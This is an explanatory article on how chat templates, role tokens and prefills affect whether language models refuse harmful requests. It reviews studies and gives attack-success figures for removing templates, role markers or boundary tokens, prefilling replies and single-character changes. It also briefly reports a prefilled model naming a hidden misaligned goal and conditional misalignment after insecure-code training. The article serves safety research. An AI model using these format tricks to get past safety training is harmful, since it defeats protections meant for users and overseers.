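# How chat templates and role tokens affect whether a language model behaves as a safe assistant

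## What is a chat template, and what does it do to the text a model reads?

A chat template is the fixed layout that turns a conversation into the single string of text a language model reads. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini display a dialogue, but the underlying model receives only that string and predicts what comes next. The template adds markers showing where each message begins and ends, and who is speaking. Developers train chat models to be helpful, keep a certain manner and decline dangerous requests, and almost all of that training uses text in this layout. This raises the question of how much of the trained behavior remains when the layout changes.

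A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to a family of open models from Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which is split into "token" and "ization". The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used library for running open models, chat models also work this way, so a conversation has to be converted into a sequence of tokens first.

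### One exchange in two forms

Suppose a person asks a chat model whether the moon or the sun is bigger, reads the answer "The sun." and then asks "By how much?" The person sees three short messages on the screen, but a model from Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, would receive a much longer string. The table shows that string from start to finish, using the layout in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* and describing the special marks in words.

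| Piece of the string, in order | What it is |
|---|---|
| A marker that opens a turn | Special token |
| The word "user" and a line break | Role token |
| "Which is bigger, the moon or the sun?" | The person's words |
| A marker that closes the turn, and a line break | End-of-turn token; the assistant header begins here |
| The opening marker, the word "model", a line break | Rest of the assistant header, with its role token |
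| "The sun." | The model's earlier reply |
| The closing marker and a line break | End-of-turn token |
| The opening marker, the word "user", a line break | Start of the second user turn |
| "By how much?" | The person's words |
| The closing marker, a line break, the opening marker, the word "model", a line break | Assistant header; the string stops here and the model continues it |

A role token names the speaker of a turn. Gemma 4's role tokens are "user", "model" and "system". Most templates use "assistant" instead of "model". The "system" turn is optional and contains a developer's standing instructions.

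The assistant header is everything between the end of the user's message and the first word of the reply. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In some formats the header is very short. The format for Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model, has one mark at the start of the user's message and one at the end. The reply follows directly, so the closing mark is the whole header.

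The header is especially important because of its position. In these models, the computation at each token can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The header comes after the user's request, so it can carry a great deal of information about the request, while the marker that opens the user's turn carries none. For that reason, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis of the template to this part.

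When the model produces the closing marker at the end of its reply, the software stops generating text. Qwen sets its end-of-turn token as the stopping signal because most frameworks expect one. If the software ignored the signal, the model would keep writing, quite possibly with a new user turn.

The string also may not be an exact record of the conversation. The software rebuilds it for every reply and may leave text out. Google, for example, tells developers to strip the model's reasoning from earlier turns before sending the history back. The software may also add text. The template for Qwen3.5, which ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF* reproduces, is a small program that loops over the messages. If a developer has given the model tools, the program adds several lines of instructions on how to call them, which neither the person nor the developer typed.

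### Base models and post-training

A developer makes a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a large amount of general text, such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, such as a chess game or a short story, in the same style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to improve the assistant's replies. This training starts with examples and then usually moves to reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

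Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, the character whose turns appear in these dialogues, from the network that generates them. They think of the network as something like an author and the Assistant as one of its characters. The distinction is needed even if one doubts the comparison, because the network can generate plenty of text that is not the Assistant's.

In the usual recipe only the Assistant's tokens count towards the training. Call the prompt $x$; it holds the system message, the user's message and the template's marks. Call the reply $y$, made up of tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$. Training on examples lowers the quantity

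$$-\log q(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ is the probability the model assigns. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use this standard loss as one part of their training objective. Every term in the sum is a prediction of a token in the reply. The prompt appears only to the right of the bar, as context: the model's predictions depend on it, but the model pays no penalty for failing to predict the prompt itself.

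In code, this means running the whole string through the network and ignoring ("masking") the errors on everything except the reply. PyTorch's *add_chat_template*, part of a library for training models, requires a template to mark the Assistant's words so that the software can mask the rest. A published summary of Qwen's *technical report* describes the objective of its chat training as ordinary next-token prediction with the tokens of user turns excluded. Few developers explain this so plainly, and masking is optional. Hugging Face's worked example formats the conversations and then passes the whole strings to the ordinary training recipe for language models, which by default trains on every token.

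Developers mask people's messages because they want the model to give good answers, and those messages contain mistakes, abuse and requests for help with crimes. A model trained to predict such messages would get better at writing them. Reinforcement learning has much the same focus on replies, but it needs no mask because it scores a reply that the model produced after a given prompt.

Post-training doesn't directly train the user's side of the conversation, but the same parameters generate both sides, so changes to one can affect the other. The template's markers appear in the context of nearly every reply that post-training shapes, so a trait could become tied to them.

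### Familiar words and reserved tokens

Pretraining prepares a network for some parts of a chat template much better than for others. Qwen lists a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 come from splitting up ordinary text and three are control tokens. One control token marks the end of a document, and the base model sees it after every document in pretraining. The other two open and close a turn in a conversation, and Qwen says its base models do not know the chat template at all. Google likewise reserves Gemma 4's control tokens in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so even a web page about chatbots should rarely, if ever, produce one.

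That is inferred from how the vocabulary works, not from a count of tokens in the training data, and it would be wrong if a developer mixed formatted conversations into pretraining. It also applies only to the markers. In Qwen's layout, the role is an ordinary word written after the opening marker, and "user" and "assistant" are common words with meanings of their own.

Some chat templates label turns with ordinary words, such as "Human" and "Assistant" in the format that Marks and colleagues describe as Anthropic's standard one. Text with a speaker's name at the start of each paragraph resembles interviews, play scripts and help-desk logs, which a base model can continue without further training. These labels therefore carry associations from pretraining, while a reserved token starts with almost none and gets most of its meaning from post-training.

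### From fourteen sample conversations to special tokens

The first chat formats used plain labels. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic got a rudimentary assistant out of a pretrained model by prompting alone. As Marks and colleagues recount, the prompt consisted of fourteen earlier conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. A new request went at the end, and the model continued the pattern. The network itself was unchanged and would have continued the first lines of a news story as a news story, so whatever helpfulness it showed lasted only as long as the prompt was there. The assistant depended entirely on its format, and post-training was meant to reduce that dependence.

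Special tokens arrived with commercial chat models. In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that GPT models had traditionally taken unstructured text, while the ChatGPT models took a sequence of messages. It added that the messages still reached the model as tokens, in a new raw format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, a guide for customers using the same model on Microsoft's cloud, says that OpenAI trained the model on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. Qwen3.5, from 2026, still uses ChatML's turn markers.

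Other developers invented their own formats, which differed even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model, but the first puts marks around the user's message and the second uses a separate token for each speaker. Hugging Face says such models perform drastically worse with the wrong format. *Templates for Chat Models*, an earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation, gives this variety as the reason for adding chat templates to the library. Each model could then come with its own format, so users no longer had to memorize it.

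Later formats mark more than who is speaking. OpenAI's Harmony format, released in August 2025 with its open gpt-oss models, has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. OpenAI states that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without it. Warnings like this concern general performance and don't establish whether a model also refuses less often when its template isn't followed.

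### Who applies the template

In a hosted chat service, the customer sends a list of messages, each with a role, and the provider's software applies the chat template to build the string the model reads, so an ordinary user of ChatGPT never handles a turn marker.

When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, whoever runs it is responsible for applying the template. Most people use software that reads the template supplied with the model, but those who write their own must reproduce the format themselves, as OpenAI notes for gpt-oss. They can also leave the template off. In lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, the guide to a common tool for testing models, the template is an option that the tester switches on. Two labs can therefore test the same model on the same questions but feed it different strings, so a published score means little unless readers know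 which string the model received.

Departures from the template also happen by accident. *Fix*, a correction to Gemma 4's template proposed by a user posting as ilayt, describes a bug that dropped the assistant header after the model had used a tool. Without the header, the model failed to produce the control tokens that mark off its reasoning, and the raw reasoning leaked into its output.

### Refusal, attack success rate and prefill

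The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many studies instead report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge that is usually another language model. The name is a little misleading because the "attack" is often just the request in plain words.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on the set of requests and on the judge. In tests by Budathoki and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had an ASR of about 3% on one set of harmful requests and about 27% on another, before any further training. A safety classifier, LLaMA-3-Guard-8B, judged the responses to the first set, and the judge that comes with the second benchmark judged the responses to the second. Comparisons are safest within one study, between conditions that use the same requests and the same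 judge.

The refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) also don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can ramble, change the subject or continue the question without refusing or helping. These replies are more likely when the template is missing and the model doesn't see its usual header. A fall in refusals may therefore overstate the danger, and a low ASR may be due more to rambling or off-topic replies than to refusals.

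A prefill is text placed at the start of the assistant's turn, which the model then continues as if it had written it. In an everyday example from Hugging Face, the developer begins the reply with the opening characters of a structured record so that the model completes the record without adding pleasantries. This works because the software omits the end-of-turn token and the string doesn't record who typed the opening words, so only their position marks them as the assistant's.

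Prefills can affect the character a model plays as well as the format of its response. Marks and colleagues began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with an unfinished sentence about hiding a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by naming the goal as making paperclips, a standard example of a misaligned AI's goal. They think it very unlikely that post-training had given the model any such goal, and suggest that it drew on fictional AIs in its pretraining text to find a plausible ending.

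### Ways of departing from the template

The smallest departure from a model's chat template is to keep the conversation but change its formatting. Someone might use another model's tokens, drop the header, or send the request with no template at all. A larger departure is to send text that isn't a conversation, such as the first paragraph of a news article or half of a computer program, and let the model continue it as a base model would.

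A prompt can also keep every token in its proper form but change who speaks next. If it ends just after the tokens that open a user's turn, the model has to write the user's message, which is the part of the dialogue that the usual training leaves out. A prefill keeps the assistant as the speaker but supplies the start of its reply. Leong and colleagues observe that refusals tend to begin immediately, often with "Sorry" as the first token, but in a prefilled reply someone else has already chosen the opening words.

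## How could one tell a trait tied to the template from a trait of the whole network?

Suppose a chat model declines nearly every harmful request in its own chat template. It may have learned to decline harmful requests in general, or only those between the template's markers. Its replies in the template would look the same either way. The training data usually can't be used to distinguish the two either, because almost all of it is in the template.

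A template-conditional trait is a trained behavior that appears with the chat template and weakens or vanishes without it. A global trait appears about equally in every format, whenever the situation calls for it. Refusal, for example, appears only when the model is given something it might refuse, so a model that completes a weather report without refusing gives no evidence about whether its refusals depend on the template. Most real traits probably lie between these two extremes.

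### A toy model of refusal

A small calculation shows why training inside one format does not answer this question. In it, a model has a refusal score $s$ and refuses with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of refusal. This score is the log-odds of refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the same scale for real models, adding up the probabilities of the tokens that typically open a refusal and converting the total into log-odds.

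In the toy model the score depends on two features:

$$s = -2 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The feature $x_1$ is 1 when the text contains a harmful request, and $x_2$ is 1 when it contains a harmful request inside the template. Each is 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, so before training, the model refuses 12% of harmful requests in any format.

Suppose the model is now trained to refuse. If $p$ is the probability of refusing, the loss on each example is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the weight $w_i$ is $-(1-p)\,x_i$. Every harmful request in the training data is inside the template, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the two gradients are equal, and each training step raises both weights by the same amount. If training lifts the score from −2 to +2, each weight gains 2. The model now refuses 88% of harmful requests inside the template. Outside it, only $x_1$ is active, so the score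 is −2 + 2 = 0 and the model refuses 50%.

Any two weights that add up to 4 fit the training data equally well, and the even split came from assuming that both features are equally strong. If the network instead represents the template feature twice as strongly, $x_2$ is 2 when active. Its weight then grows twice as fast and each unit of weight counts double, so the feature contributes four times as much to the total (3.2 against 0.8). The refusal rate is still 88% inside the template but only 23% outside it. Real networks have many overlapping features spread over many layers and may not divide the total equally among them, so the 50% is only an illustration and doesn't predict how they will behave.

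Training on harmful examples outside the template would determine how much of the refusal comes from each feature, because those examples activate only $x_1$. If the developer trains the model to refuse them as firmly as it does inside the template, the refusal must come entirely from $x_1$. If the examples instead hold the off-template score at −2, it must come entirely from the template feature.

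| Harmful examples in training | Credit to "harmful request" | Credit to "harmful request inside the template" | Refusal in the template | Refusal outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the template only, equal features | 2 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| In the template only, template feature twice as strong | 0.8 | 3.2 | 88% | 23% |
| Also outside it, with refusals | 4 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Also outside it, with no added refusal | 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

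### How real models divide the credit

Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all its training data, showed a problem much like the toy model's. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, each followed by a correction. The false premise and a particular way of asking about inventions always appeared together. The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, so it had partly learned to respond to the question format. When the researchers retrained the model with some true cases included, it made this mistake less often and still rejected over 90% of the false claims. They observe that post-training data shows a model that a behavior should occur but rarely specifies all the conditions under which it should.

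Contrasting examples can also tie a trait to its context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to. Models trained on that dataset alone give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of this dataset and ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. Even with 90% insecure code, the rate without this cue stayed below 0.4%. The helpful conversations seem to have worked like the last row of the table, by showing the model where the behavior didn't belong. The cue was a system prompt and not the template itself,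 but a test without the cue would have missed nearly all of the problem.

The opposite approach is to place safety examples outside the chat format. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes base models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. On a test of harmful text completion, the attack success rates were 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions of the method, compared with 9.89% for ordinary pretraining. Safety examples outside the template can therefore change how a model behaves outside it.

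Without such examples, it is hard to predict how much a trait will depend on the template. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, use "conditionalization" to mean roughly the same thing as a template-conditional trait, except that the condition can be any fixed pattern in the training data. They trained models to show pairs of traits, such as answering in French and being playful, with the same irrelevant sentence in every training prompt. When tested without that sentence, the models showed some of the traits much less, or not at all. But when the traits were answering in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant sentences had no such effect and even helped the traits spread to a new set of questions. Each result comes from a single training run, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

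The wording of a fixed prompt can also matter. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on replies that were always in Spanish and in capitals, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model answered in English but kept the capitals, so only the Spanish had become conditional on the instruction, though both traits came from the same replies. When Riché and Warncke repeated this kind of experiment, a fixed instruction suppressed both traits. A finding about one trait in one format may therefore not hold for other traits or formats.

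Riché and Warncke also warn that a trait can become tied to the chat template's special tokens around the system prompt, even if the prompt's content varies throughout training. The trait then weakens when a test leaves the system prompt out. They mention this in a footnote and give no measurements there.

### The carry-over ratio

To compare studies, it helps to have one number for how much of a trained behavior survives outside the template. The carry-over ratio is a yardstick defined here for that purpose, and is not an established measure. Let $E$ be the effect of post-training on refusal in a given format:

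$$E = \text{refusal rate of the post-trained model} - \text{refusal rate of its base model}$$

Both models must receive the same harmful requests in the same format. The carry-over ratio is then

$$C = \frac{E_{\text{off-template}}}{E_{\text{in-template}}}.$$

In an invented example, the base model refuses 20% of harmful requests inside the template and the post-trained model refuses 95%, so post-training added 75 percentage points. Outside the template, the base model refuses 5% and the post-trained model refuses 50%, so post-training added 45 points. The ratio is 45/75 = 0.6, meaning three-fifths of the effect carried over outside the template.

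A ratio near 1 suggests a trait of the whole network, and a ratio near 0 suggests one tied to the template. The ratio can also exceed 1, and it is negative if post-training raises refusal in one format and lowers it in the other.

The base model's figures can change the conclusion. If the post-trained model still refuses 95% in the template and 50% outside it, but the base model already refused 45% in the template and 5% outside, then post-training added 50 points in the template and 45 outside, a ratio of 0.9. The post-trained model's refusals still fall by 45 points outside the template, but 40 of those points were already there in the base model.

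The ratio compares percentages, so it only indirectly measures how the network divided the credit. In the toy model with equal features, the ratio is 0.5, which matches the division exactly. With a stronger template feature, it is about 0.15, although the "harmful request" feature received 0.2 of the credit. The two differ because the same change in score moves the refusal rate less near 0% or 100% than in the middle.

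The ratio also becomes unstable when post-training adds few refusals in the template. Some chat models rarely refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful queries. Other models already refuse almost every harmful request before post-training. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base models on 200 harmful requests and reports refusal rates of 29.5% for Ministral, 47.5% for LLaMA and 97.5% for Qwen. Post-training could add refusals on only five requests for Qwen, so a judge that misread one or two replies could change the ratio greatly. In such cases it is better to report the four refusal rates without the ratio.

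### Why refusals might fall outside the template

If a model's measured refusal rate is lower outside its template, its tendency to refuse may depend on the template. The text may also contain no request to refuse, or the unfamiliar format may make the model less coherent, causing the judge to misclassify its output. More than one of these explanations can be true, and each needs its own control.

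To establish that the trait is conditional, one has to show that the effect of post-training shrank, which requires a comparison with the base model. Base models already refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%, so much of the refusal that seems to come from post-training may have existed before it.

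The baseline has to use exactly the same string, because base models are very sensitive to small edits. In a follow-up test reported in the discussion below that post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the text had plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With two opening sentences about a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of its refusals were just claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

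Sometimes an identical string isn't practical. Kissane and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in Gemma's own chat template, so they replaced the role word "model" with "assistant" and added colons. With the original template, the base model's refusal rate would probably have been very low because it wasn't responding to the instructions. That would have exaggerated the effect of post-training in the template and made the carry-over ratio too small.

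Without chat formatting, the model may also not treat the text as a request. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an unformatted request for a poem about cats, the model continued the text as though it were part of a code file. It would be odd to call this a refusal to write poetry. If the model did the same with a harmful request, it would be equally odd to count the missing refusal as a safety failure.

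To test this, one can keep the request the same and change only the markers. Budathoki and colleagues removed the tokens that mark the start of the text and the ends of turns, removed the role markers, or replaced the whole template with a plain layout that labels an instruction and a response. They also sent the request with nothing around it. That test is less certain because, as the cat poem shows, a bare sentence can look like part of another document, whereas the labeled layout makes it clear that someone is asking and that an answer should follow.

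Testing a trait in one altered format isn't enough, because the network may process that format much like the template. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examines behaviors that training had tied to a particular prompt. Other prompts could bring those behaviors back, and they did so more strongly when they produced internal activations closer to those of the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between the texts. If chat templates work the same way, a trait tied to the template could still appear in a format that looks new to a person. Showing that refusal is a trait of the whole network would therefore require tests in several quite different formats.

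When the text isn't a conversation at all, it is better to measure whether the model completes harmful text than to count refusals, because a model can avoid harmful completions by changing the subject without refusing. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes a test of this sort for base models, in which a standard model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 44% and a model with safety-focused pretraining had 11%.

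Incoherence is harder to rule out, since rambling lowers both the refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR). Budathoki and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed the refusal direction from a Llama model's internal activations. This direction separates requests the model refuses from those it answers, so removing it should have made the model comply more often. Instead, its ASR on 40 harmful prompts fell from 35% to 20%. Nine of the 40 replies were repetitive or off-topic, compared with one before, and the judge had scored them as not complying. This experiment changed the network, not the prompt, but a confusing format could lower the ASR in the same way.

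If a judge detects refusals by matching set phrases, a format that changes how refusals are worded could also appear to reduce them. Kissane and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with words such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and expected to miss some refusals by base models, whose wording is less uniform. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. Reading a sample of the replies is an easy way to catch missed refusals.

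The other part of the control is to give the model ordinary tasks in the same altered format. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's training data for extracting information from text, without changing their content. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, changed very little. A change in format can therefore hurt performance on tasks unrelated to safety. If refusals fall but scores on ordinary tasks hold steady, general confusion is a poor explanation for the lost refusals.

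If both fall, the result is harder to interpret, because post-training also teaches the model to follow instructions and answer sensibly. Calculating a carry-over ratio for these abilities too would help, using the base model's task scores as the baseline. If refusal and instruction-following both had a ratio of about 0.6, refusal would be no more closely tied to the template than the rest of the Assistant's behavior. A ratio of 0.2 for refusal and 0.9 for instruction-following would be more worrying, because the model would still be a capable assistant but would have lost most of its trained caution.

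Few experiments include all of these controls. Budathoki and colleagues tested a good range of formats, but they measured ordinary task performance only in the chat template, and their "base" models had already been trained to follow instructions. Their results can show that refusal changes with the format, but they can't rule out a general loss of competence or provide a carry-over ratio.

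## How much does refusal weaken when the template is altered or removed?

Small open chat models usually answer more harmful requests when the chat template is missing, but the effect varies widely with the model and the set of requests. The attack success rate (ASR) may nearly triple, rise by about a quarter, or fall.

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that input departing from the expected format could bypass the safety training of all eight chat models tested. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that changing one character made most of the eight open models studied far more likely to answer harmful requests, though Llama-2 and Llama-3 were almost unaffected. Those models are old now, and neither study set out to measure how much each part of the template contributes to refusal.

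### Three small models with and without their templates

The most useful recent figures come from Budathoki and colleagues (September 2026). They mainly studied how further training affects refusal, but they also tested their models before that training, as Meta, Google and Alibaba had released them. The models are the instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B, all small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

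Each model received the same harmful requests in its own chat template and in a plain format. The plain format still labels the instruction and the response, so it is clear that an answer is expected.

The requests came from two benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. For HarmBench, the researchers took 320 harmful behaviors and had another language model write five prompts for each, 1,600 in total. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 categories. Each benchmark comes with its own judge. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

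| Model | HarmBench, chat template | HarmBench, plain format | SORRY-Bench, chat template | SORRY-Bench, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.18% | 35.44% | 26.72% | 35.15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.56% | 17.75% | 16.04% | 19.92% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 17.69% | 33.94% | 36.29% | 44.92% |

In all six comparisons, the models gave harmful answers more often in the plain format than in their chat templates. Llama changed the most. On HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to about 195 of the 1,600 prompts when they were in its chat template and to 567 when they were in the plain format. Qwen's attack success rate nearly doubled, while Gemma's rose by only six percentage points.

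The increases on SORRY-Bench are much smaller than on HarmBench, between four and nine points, even though the models and formats are the same. The higher starting rates on SORRY-Bench don't explain this, because the gap remains on the log-odds scale from the toy model of refusal, where Llama's ASR rises by about 1.4 on HarmBench and only 0.4 on SORRY-Bench. The benchmarks use different requests and different judges, and we can't tell from these figures which difference matters more. Even for one model, a single number would be a misleading summary of the template's effect.

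Gemma's 3.9-point rise on SORRY-Bench could also be chance, since with 440 requests the standard error of the difference is roughly 2.6 points. This estimate treats the two runs as independent samples, which probably overstates the error because both runs used the same requests.

Qwen's chat template includes a default system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The plain format omits this message, so some of Qwen's change may come from losing an English instruction rather than special tokens. Llama's template also has a system message, while Gemma's has none. Gemma changed the least, which hints that the system message may matter, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

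### Removing one part of the template at a time

Budathoki and colleagues also removed parts of the template to see whether particular tokens were responsible. The table gives the HarmBench results without the boundary tokens (those at the start of the text and the ends of turns), without the role markers, and without any template.

| What the model received | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
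|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.18% | 11.56% | 17.69% |
| Template without boundary tokens | 16.38% | 15.69% | 32.44% |
| Template without role markers | 22.31% | 17.81% | 48.75% |
| Plain format with labels | 35.44% | 17.75% | 33.94% |
| Request alone | 35.69% | 14.50% | 32.13% |

The attack success rate (ASR) against Llama rises with each row of the table as less of the familiar layout remains, although the last two rows are practically equal. Labeling the instruction and the response in plain words didn't restore any of the lost refusal. If all models behaved like Llama, it would be reasonable to say that refusal weakens in proportion to how much of the template is gone.

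Gemma's ASR varies little, with its highest rate only about six points above its lowest. When Gemma receives the request alone, its ASR is three points higher than with the full template, but that difference may be due to chance. Its standard error is about 1.2 points if all 1,600 prompts are treated as independent. But the prompts come in groups of five about the same behavior, and if the prompts in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the standard error could be as high as 2.7 points.

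Qwen's results are the strangest of the three. Removing only the boundary tokens raises its ASR about as much as removing the entire template. Removing only the role markers makes it give harmful answers to 780 prompts, compared with 514 when the entire template is removed.

This result rules out the simplest account, in which some token adds a fixed amount of refusal. If the role markers worked that way, removing them along with the rest of the template would weaken refusal at least as much as removing them alone. Instead, it weakens refusal much less in Qwen and slightly less in Gemma. The role markers do seem to matter more than the boundary tokens, since removing them raised the ASR more in all three models, but their effect evidently depends on what else is in the string.

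One possible explanation for Qwen's result is that the remaining turn markers still prompt it to answer helpfully, while the cue for caution is gone. Another is that Qwen is no more cautious when it sees the bare request, but more often rambles or continues the question, which the judge scores as harmless. If so, the 32.13% understates how much refusal was lost, and the same could be true of Gemma's 14.50%. The ASR alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

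### Newer and larger models

A second set of measurements from 2026 agrees with the first for Llama and contradicts it for Qwen. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, mainly study a different weakness, but they also asked two chat models 210 ordinary harmful questions with and without the template. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions with the template and 32.9% without it. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 42.4% with the template and 24.3% without it.

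It isn't clear why Qwen3-4B went the other way. The model may have stopped answering without its template. Kim and colleagues print a sample reply from the larger Qwen3-32B that continues the user's message instead of responding to it, and a judge would normally score such text as harmless or nearly so. They also observe that Qwen3-4B tends to reinterpret a harmful request in a safe way instead of refusing, and a strict judge could mistake some of those replies for harmful ones.

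The judge in this study was strict. It scored each reply from 0 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as a successful attack, even though the judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as meaning no harmful content. Counting only scores above 0.5 would have cut the overall attack success rate on these questions from 26.4% to 13.8%. Kim and colleagues don't break the lower figure down by format, so the reversal might shrink or disappear under a higher threshold. On one set of Llama's replies, their judge rated 32.9% harmful, human readers 24.8%, and a commercial moderation service 5.7%.

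All of these models have at most eight billion parameters, and most date from 2024. No one appears to have published a test of how often a large 2026 model refuses ordinary harmful requests with and without its template. Outsiders usually can't run such a test on a hosted model. They could run it on the largest open models, but few academic groups have the hardware.

The closest evidence on larger models concerns political censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open models that often refuse, deflect or make false statements when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. They wrote 90 questions and collected more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against. With the chat template, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty.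 When they used plain text without the template, honesty scores rose considerably, and refusals and false statements became less common.

These results show that the trained behavior of very large models can change substantially outside the usual conversation format, but not that the template tokens were responsible. The plain text also introduced a different speaker, who was supposed to be unbiased, and the model wrote that speaker's words. The model's reasoning differed too, since its answers in the template came after private reasoning. And a method that kept the conversation format worked about as well on the same three models, so leaving the template wasn't necessary for the improvement. A cleaner test would change only the template tokens.

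### The missing baseline

Budathoki and colleagues report only two of the four numbers in the carry-over ratio, both for the post-trained model. The missing numbers, for the pretrained model, could change the conclusion. One can calculate the ratio from the ASR by using the reduction due to post-training in place of the increase in refusals. If the pretrained version of Llama gave harmful answers to 60% of the HarmBench prompts in both formats, post-training would have reduced the ASR by about 48 points in the template and 25 in the plain format, for a ratio of 0.51. But the pretrained model might give harmful answers to only 30% of the prompts in the chat template, because the special tokens disrupt its output, and still to 60% in the plain format. The reductions would then be 18 and 25 points, for a ratio of 1.4. The published figures for Llama fit both cases, so we can't tell from them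 whether half of the trained caution was lost outside the template or none of it.

A real baseline could easily be that uneven. The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* refused about half of the harmful instructions, and small edits to the text can change a base model's behavior drastically. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 200 unsafe requests, starting its replies with various prewritten openings. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and whitespace produced harmful-response rates of 42.4% and 0.2%.

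Kim and colleagues included a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose attack success rate on complete questions was 0% because it ended its text almost immediately. Taken at face value, this figure would imply that post-training made Llama more dangerous. No study of refusal in a recent model seems to test both the base and chat versions in both formats and also check that the replies make sense.

### What a chat model says about itself

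Chat models often add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" when asked about their own nature. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) provides a partial baseline for this kind of stated identity. It tested eight pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters. The base models received prompts as plain text, and the instruct models received the same prompts both as plain text and in the chat template. Another language model judged the replies, and its disclaimer labels matched a person's on all 87 replies that both labeled.

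On prompts about the model itself, base models gave disclaimers in 12% of replies. Instruct models gave them in 36% of replies without the template and 53% with it. The increase over base models was therefore 24 points without the template and 41 with it, a carry-over ratio of about 0.59. This would put disclaimers between a global trait and a template-conditional one.

That ratio is approximate. Maczan didn't test the base models inside the chat template, so the calculation uses their plain-text rate for both formats. If the base models gave disclaimers in 25% of their replies inside the template, the ratio would be 0.86.

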